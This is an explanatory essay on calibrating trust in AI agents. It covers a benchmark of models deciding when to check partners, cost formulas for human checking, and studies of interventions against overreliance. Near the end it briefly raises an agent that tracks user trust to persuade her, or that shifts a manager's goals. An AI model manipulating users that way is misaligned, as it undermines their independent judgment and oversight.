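The *regret* of an action is its expected cost minus that of the best action, *Q*ₜ(*h*, *a*) − *V*ₜ(*h*). Choosing the backup has a regret of 7.54 − 6.63 = 0.91. The higher cost of the first job accounts for 0.68 of this. The other 0.23 is the *value of the information* the agent gave up, since seeing the partner work would have helped it make a better decision about the last job.

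Chu and Huang tested seven models:

| Model | Decisions that were optimal | Scenarios with all three optimal | Needless tests (of 32) | Accepted a small cost to learn more (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
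| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |

Chu and Huang also measured how serious the mistakes were, which the percentage of optimal decisions doesn't show. They divided each regret by the difference between the best and worst available actions. On this measure, DeepSeek averaged 1.2% and Gemini 3.7%, although DeepSeek made slightly fewer optimal decisions. Some of DeepSeek's errors were answers that the scoring software couldn't read.

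### Tests that cost more than they save

In 32 scenarios, the best first decision was to test neither partner, but six of the seven models often tested one anyway. In one scenario, an archive team can test a junior source before relying on it. The test costs 0.30, and its result would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average. Testing therefore raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262, a regret of about 0.25. Only Sol skipped the test. Gemini tested the source, saw it succeed and made the best choices from then on, so its mistake would not show up in a review of its later decisions alone.

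Of the 108 needless tests that the models bought, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free, because they could not have reduced later costs. A test is worthless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. For example, if the email agent is going to leave a two-hour gap after a plumber's job anyway, it gains nothing by finding out how punctual he is.

Models can also test too little. In the 42 scenarios where a test was worthwhile, Haiku skipped it 8 times and Qwen 5 times. Some models also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, an agent can follow one adviser's route at an expected immediate cost of 1.860 or reserve both advisers' routes for 1.837. Following one route shows whether that adviser was right, while reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked. The extra information reduces the expected total cost from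 9.282 to 8.681.

Sonnet and Haiku reserved both routes. Sonnet made the same kind of mistake in all seven scenarios that had a matching version with an explicit audit, but it always bought the audit in those matching versions. Its willingness to pay for checks was therefore a poor guide to how well it learned about its partners.

### Responding to evidence in the right way

A model can change its behaviour in the right direction and still rely on a partner too little. Chu and Huang tested this with 36 pairs of histories. In 31 pairs, the best decision differed between the two histories, and in the other five it was the same. In one of those five, the partner succeeded at a Y job in one history and failed at it in the other, which was irrelevant to how well it would do at X.

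Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek correctly changed or kept their decisions in all 36 pairs of decisions, but both decisions were optimal in only 35 pairs for Gemini, 31 for Sonnet and 34 for DeepSeek. One scenario offered a cheap default contract, a more expensive one that rewarded performance, and a guaranteed one. The default contract was best if the partner had passed a quality check, and the performance contract was best if the partner had failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and the guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to be more cautious after a failure, but they bought too much protection in both cases.

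Models also helped the wrong partner. In an assembly task, an agent could improve either the timing of the work or the compatibility of the parts for the same price. Help would raise the success rate for timing from 69% to about 85%, and for compatibility from 55% to 77.5%. Sonnet chose compatibility, which had more room to improve. But timing mattered more for the later jobs, so the expected total cost was 14.3, compared with 12.4 for helping with timing.

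The models could have made these errors because they misjudged the partner, or because they judged it correctly but then decided poorly. To separate the two, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states in 24 scenarios. Given these probabilities, Luna corrected four of the mistakes it had made after the same events but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six but made five new ones. Better estimates of a partner's reliability therefore don't guarantee better decisions about when to rely on it.

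### Scripted partners and real ones

Sol's result shows that a language model can make nearly perfect decisions about reliance when it knows the rules. But nobody tells the email agent that a plumber is punctual with probability 0.7, or how much a missed appointment costs the firm in lost customers. It has to estimate both, often from a handful of jobs, and a model that is good at calculating expected costs may be bad at estimating these inputs.

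Some of the extra caution might also be sensible outside the benchmark. The archive's test saves only 0.046 if the stated probabilities are correct, but its result could be worth much more if they might be wrong. Models that distrust stated probabilities would do badly in these scenarios but might do better at a firm with unreliable records.

Each scenario also has only three decisions, which leaves out slow changes in a partner's ability and the gradual building of a reputation. Each model went through each scenario once, so the results don't show how much its decisions would vary between attempts. Chu and Huang designed all 324 scenarios themselves from 74 templates, so the scenarios are less varied than their number suggests.

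A scripted partner also resents the agent's decisions only in ways that the script includes. Chu and Huang cite evidence that intrusive oversight can reduce people's effort, and a few of their scenarios include such reactions, but as fixed probabilities given to the model. If the email agent asks a real, reliable plumber to confirm every finishing time, it can't look up when he will stop checking and start replying "yes" to every request.

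## What keeps trust in line with reliability?

Just as an agent has to decide when to check on a plumber, the manager at the plumbing firm has to decide when to check on her email agent. Checking one of its outputs pays if

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *L* > *k*

Checking an output is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L* > *k*, where *p* is the chance that the output is right, *q* is the chance that a check catches an error and averts the harm, *L* is the loss the error would cause, and *k* is the cost of checking. Suppose a wrong quote costs the firm $100, the manager's checks catch 80% of errors, and each check costs $3 of her time. If 95% of the agent's quotes are right, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4 on average, which is more than it costs. If 97% are right, a check saves only $2.40, which is less than it costs.

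The break-even accuracy is 1 − *k* / (*q* × *L*), and it depends heavily on the stakes:

| Loss from an error | Accuracy above which a $3 check doesn't pay |
|---|---|
| $20 | 81% |
| $100 | 96% |
| $1,000 | 99.6% |
| $10,000 | 99.96% |

If an agent is right 95% of the time at every task, a manager can sensibly let it send $20 reminders without checking them first, and still check every $1,000 quote.

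The rule can mislead someone who is bad at checking. If the manager catches only half of the errors, checking a $100 quote from the 95% agent saves an average of $2.50, which no longer covers the cost of the check. But this is no reason to trust the agent more. Errors still cost the firm an average of $5 per quote, so she should find a better checker, or stop delegating quotes if the agent saves less than that.

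Making the agent's work easier to check helps, as does making the agent more accurate. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, suggests asking a vendor whether the system can detect its own errors and whether users can trace its citations, instead of how accurate it is. Incentives also matter because the manager spends the time checking but the owner bears most of the loss from missed errors, so the manager may check less than the owner would like. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) accounts for this difference by giving the worker and the institution separate payoffs.

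### How long to check, and at which step

Checking is rarely all or nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats it as a search in which the chance of finding an error after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If an error costs *R* minutes to repair when someone finds it and *c* minutes when nobody does, checking pays only when the error rate is above κ / (*c* − *R*). Above that point, the best time to spend is

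*V* = κ × ln(error rate / break-even rate)

With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, the break-even rate is 0.85%. A person should then spend about 12 minutes checking each draft from an agent that gets 10% of drafts wrong, and about 4 minutes if it gets 2% wrong. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because she spends less time checking the better agent's drafts. Improving the agent therefore saves her time without reducing the errors that go out, until the agent is so good that she should stop checking. Lijo reports that this result fails with some other formulas for finding errors.

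Trusting too much usually wastes more time than trusting too little. If 10% of drafts are wrong and a person believes only 2% are, she loses about 12 minutes per draft by Lijo's formulas, including the time later spent sorting out missed errors. If she believes 50% are wrong, she loses about 4 minutes on unnecessary checking. She would need about 350 consecutive drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%.

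When an agent works through many steps, the timing of checks matters too. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the whole task is right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). An error in the second step can spoil the next eight if the person checks only at the end, but only the next three if she checks after the fifth. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, wrote a program that places checks to minimise the expected time spent confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of people preferred them. Checks at other points might have done as well, so this comparison doesn't show that the program's timing was the best possible.

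### Better judgment or less reliance?

The manager can apply the checking rule well only if her estimate of *p* is about right, and researchers have tried many ways to improve such estimates. A common mistake is to judge these interventions only by whether people follow bad advice less often, because someone who becomes suspicious of all advice will follow both bad and good advice less often.

When the manager sorted messages by urgency, she followed the agent in 75% of the disputed cases where it was right and in 60% of those where it was wrong. Suppose a stern warning lowers these figures to 57% and 40%. Her overreliance has dropped by 20 percentage points, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two changes:

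sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

*H* is the share of right advice the manager follows, *F* is the share of wrong advice she follows, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to AI advice in this way. The manager's sensitivity is about 0.4 both before and after the warning, so only her criterion has changed. If she had still followed 75% of the right advice but only 40% of the wrong advice, her sensitivity would have risen to 0.9.

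Relying less on both right and wrong answers can still be an improvement if the stakes are high enough. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines overreliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes". Before the warning, the manager rejects 10 right answers and follows 12 wrong ones in her 60 disputed cases. Afterwards she rejects 17 right answers and follows 8 wrong ones, so she makes 25 mistakes instead of 22. But if following a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm falls from 70 to 57.

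To distinguish better judgment from general caution, a study must include both right and wrong advice, randomly assign who gets the intervention, and report how often people follow each kind of advice. It should then test whether the intervention changes people's response to wrong advice more than their response to right advice.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. Half of the AI's advice was good. One group saw a standing reminder to verify the advice, another saw highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and a third had to work out the answer from the AI's reasoning. The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For estimates, any movement towards the advice counts.

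| Task and intervention | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: none | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Logic: reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Logic: uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Logic: answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Estimates: none | 91% | 85% | 6 |
| Estimates: reminder to verify | 91% | 78% | 13 |
| Estimates: uncertain words highlighted | 93% | 77% | 16 |
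| Estimates: answer left out | 67% | 57% | 10 |

Leaving out the answer made people follow bad estimates much less often, but it reduced how often they followed good ones by nearly as much. Most of the effect was lower reliance overall. Only the reminder on logic questions significantly improved how well people used the advice, judged by the ratio of the two rates (p = 0.04). It was one of twelve related tests, so the result could easily be chance.

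The interventions also had side effects. With highlighting on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had misjudged the advice than when they had judged it well. For estimates, leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer.

### Prompt feedback on outcomes

The most direct remedy is feedback on whether the agent was right. In a randomised test by Jones and colleagues, feedback made students much warier of an adviser that had always been wrong, but also more likely to follow a previously reliable one when it made a mistake. Feedback helps people estimate how often an agent is right, but doesn't tell them whether its current advice is right.

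Feedback can also be slow. The manager may learn within hours that an appointment was wrong, but only months later that a quote was too low. She can learn sooner by having someone check a random sample of quotes each week, including ones she has already approved, and tell her the results.

People can misplace their trust in an AI even when they get immediate feedback. In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors learned the correct diagnosis after every case. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures don't prove that trust caused the mistakes, because doctors who trusted the AI more may also have been less sure of their own diagnoses.

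### Showing how uncertain the agent is

An agent that can tell its good answers from its bad ones saves people a lot of checking. Suppose 95% of the email agent's quotes are right overall, but it marks half of them as 99% certain and the other half as 91% certain, and both figures are accurate. With the costs above, checking every quote saves an average of $1 per quote after paying for the checks. Checking only the less certain half saves $2.10 per quote and takes half the work.

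Stating an AI's certainty helps only if the stated certainty is accurate and people use it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and showed them an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about the AI's uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays: a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

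None of the displays made people more accurate, and scores were between 62% and 66% in all four groups. Highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the rise was similar when the AI was right (83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (52% to 57%). The other two displays didn't change agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

More worryingly, people who saw scores for separate steps checked other sources less. They followed a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear display of doubt let people judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. But people were replacing an independent check with the model's own scores, which often remained high when it was wrong.

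The three displays differed in design and in how they estimated uncertainty, as well as in level of detail, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. Participants also gave no answer before seeing the AI's, so some of their agreement with it is coincidence. In Bo and colleagues' logic task, highlighting uncertain words was associated with less reliance. A firm that wants to use such a display should therefore first count how many of the outputs marked 91% are right, and then test whether its own staff do more checking of outputs marked as uncertain.

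### Disclosing limitations

A warning about a system's limits should help people recognise when it will fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK who judged an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. For each of 15 cases, they saw the AI's prediction, a score for its reliability and a map of the areas that influenced it. They then rated their trust from 0 to 100 and estimated the prediction's accuracy.

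Before starting, one group saw no examples. A second saw examples in which the AI was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction even though the skin was the same.

People's trust did not depend on whether the examples showed a confident or an unconfident AI. The researchers also compared how well each group's case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance. Only the group that learned about distorted photographs differed from the group with no examples, and only on three of the six performance measures. That group's scores on a general trust questionnaire showed no reliable effect once the researchers accounted for people's backgrounds.

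People's trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising, because nobody told them which predictions were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between case-by-case trust and performance, and the introduction about 3%. But much of this could be due to how the gap is calculated, since it changes with the AI's performance even when trust stays the same. If everyone gave a rating of 70, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would seem perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off, even though nobody had noticed any difference. On the trust questionnaire, the cases explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, but 12% of the variation in the gap between scores and performance.

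Information about a system can also change people's beliefs about it without changing their behaviour. In a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites Bo and colleagues' results as evidence of the same effect. That interpretation fits the estimation task better than the logic task, where the reminder did change behaviour.

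A disclosure is probably more useful if people can recognise when it applies and know what to do. For example, a manager whose agent writes emails can act on "It has no prices for evening work, so check those quotes", because it applies to only a few emails. "This assistant can make mistakes" applies to every email, so it doesn't help the manager decide which ones to check.

### Asking for the person's own answer first

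Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The usual method is to ask for their own answer first, so that they can compare the two and are likely to notice a disagreement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that, in single decisions, forcing reduces overreliance more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

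*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that in one study, when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

It is less clear how to make people think carefully about longer AI work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some imagined changing one of its steps, some did both, and the rest did neither.

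People who considered the assumptions accepted flawed drafts significantly less often than people who imagined changing a step, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions. However, neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. After adjustment for the task and people's backgrounds, those who considered the assumptions had lower odds of judging the draft correctly than those who answered no questions (odds ratio 0.45). The experiment therefore gives little reason to add either kind of question, although participants found the questions about changing a step more helpful.

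Many experiments on other interventions, including Bo and colleagues', ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. This already involves some forcing, so overreliance may be worse in everyday use.

Forcing also takes time. If the manager has to write her own reply before seeing the agent's, the agent saves her none. By the checking rule, forcing makes sense only for decisions with a large *L*, or for a small sample. For example, she could sort ten messages a day by urgency without seeing the agent's answers, then look closely at the ones on which she and the agent disagree. *Beyond AI advice* has the person and the AI judge separately and then combines their judgments, so that neither can influence the other.

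### Training

Training can teach people about the task, the AI or themselves. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) found that misjudging the AI's competence can lead to overreliance, and misjudging one's own can lead to underreliance. A manager who overestimates her skill at pricing will reject good quotes from the agent, however much she knows about it. Practice on cases with known answers, scored separately for the manager and the agent, would correct both misjudgments.

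Some training improves people's ability to discriminate rather than just making them more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts got better at telling AI-generated pictures from real ones. Their sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), with no significant change in their criterion, which is how readily they called a picture AI-generated. An improvement of this size would take someone who labelled 70% of the AI pictures and 30% of the real ones as AI-generated to about 76% and 24%. The gain is modest, and recognising artificial pictures is a different skill from recognising bad advice. But measuring sensitivity separately from criterion was the right test, because 50 of the 57 training pictures were AI-generated and the analysts could easily have learned to call everything fake.

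Years of experience only partly protect people from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The ten correct suggestions had given all the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and real products may make such errors far less often.

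### Warnings triggered by high trust

People soon stop noticing a warning that appears every time. An alternative is to intervene only when a person seems to trust the agent too much or too little. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with laypeople answering science questions and with doctors making diagnoses. Everyone worked through 30 problems and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each. After a rating below 5, the AI added reasons for its next answer, and after a rating above 8, it added one or two reasons why its next answer might be wrong.

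When trust was high, the reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10–23%, depending on the task. The sum of overreliance and underreliance also fell, by 19–36%, so people weren't just rejecting everything. Showing the same reasons every time helped less, and in one version of the science task it made decisions worse when trust was high. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high. For distrustful people, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce underreliance.

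The approach also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1. In disagreements that occurred when people's trust was very low or very high, their final answers were right 68% of the time with the interventions and 58% without them. Each group had only 30 people. The interventions may also have changed who reached very low or very high trust, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair.

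People don't rate their trust after every email in normal use, so the researchers tried to infer the ratings from the AI's recent record and people's decisions. Their methods were poor at detecting very high or low trust (F1 scores of 0.5 or less, where 1 is perfect). Also, if an agent is right 99% of the time, a trust rating of 9 may be sensible, and a list of doubts could lead people to reject good advice.

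Ding and colleagues instead have their chatbot warn the user and send the language model an extra instruction when estimated trust exceeds estimated trustworthiness by more than a set threshold. This is the right comparison in principle, but an error in either estimate can trigger a needless warning or prevent a useful one. An agent that tracks how much a user trusts it could also use that information to persuade her, so the firm should know what the agent measures and when those measurements change its advice.

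### Is calibration the right aim?

All these interventions aim to match people's trust to an agent's reliability. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this is the wrong aim for many decisions. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, as it in fact is. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Her trust in the tool's answer was justified, but we can infer little from that about whether she decided well.

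One of their argument's two main premises is that relying on an AI is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience. A study that tests only whether she should have followed the tool leaves out these options.

The other premise is that calibration makes sense only in what decision theorists call a small world, where the options, goals and possible outcomes are known. Calibration requires a correct answer to judge the AI against and a standard that stays the same. In a large world, people may not know what could happen or even what they want, and talking to an AI may change their goals. Benk and Sokol conclude that researchers should study how people and AI systems work out the goals, options and method of deciding, instead of treating reliance as the whole problem.

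One view is that calibration only needs a better definition. Guo and colleagues (2024) measure reliance against the best decision a rational person could make with the same information. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), they conclude that people with AI help often do worse than the AI alone because they follow it when their own judgment would have been better. Benk and Sokol answer that this framework assumes the goals and values are already known, when settling them is the hard part of the problem.

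A better reply starts from Mayer and colleagues' question, "to do what?" The hiker had good reason to trust the tool to find the shorter path, but no reason to trust it to find a safe path in a thunderstorm. If she had calibrated her trust task by task, she would have distinguished between these tasks, so her mistake is an example of poor calibration rather than a case that calibration can't handle.

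Most large decisions contain small ones. Suppose the manager asks the agent whether the firm should start installing heat pumps. Nobody can say that its advice has an 80% chance of being right. But its figures for subsidies, training costs and local competitors can be right or wrong, and she can use the checking rule to decide which of them to verify. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and say that trust still matters. They show that calibration has a limit, which is a weaker claim than their title makes.

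But even if every figure were correct, the manager could still be asking the wrong question, since the firm might do better to hire another plumber for ordinary boilers. The analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' study were in a similar position, because the agent steered their choices between defensible methods and there was no error to detect. If the agent also persuades the manager that growth matters more than steady income, she will judge its advice by a goal it gave her.

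Researchers would have to study how people reached such decisions. Benk and Sokol admit that this is difficult, and they propose no measure of a good process. Few people would call the hiker's choice a success, however well she had reasoned. One modest precaution is to apply cognitive forcing to goals as well as answers. Before asking about heat pumps, the manager could write down what she wants for the firm and two other ways to get it, then check which of these the agent's advice leaves out.
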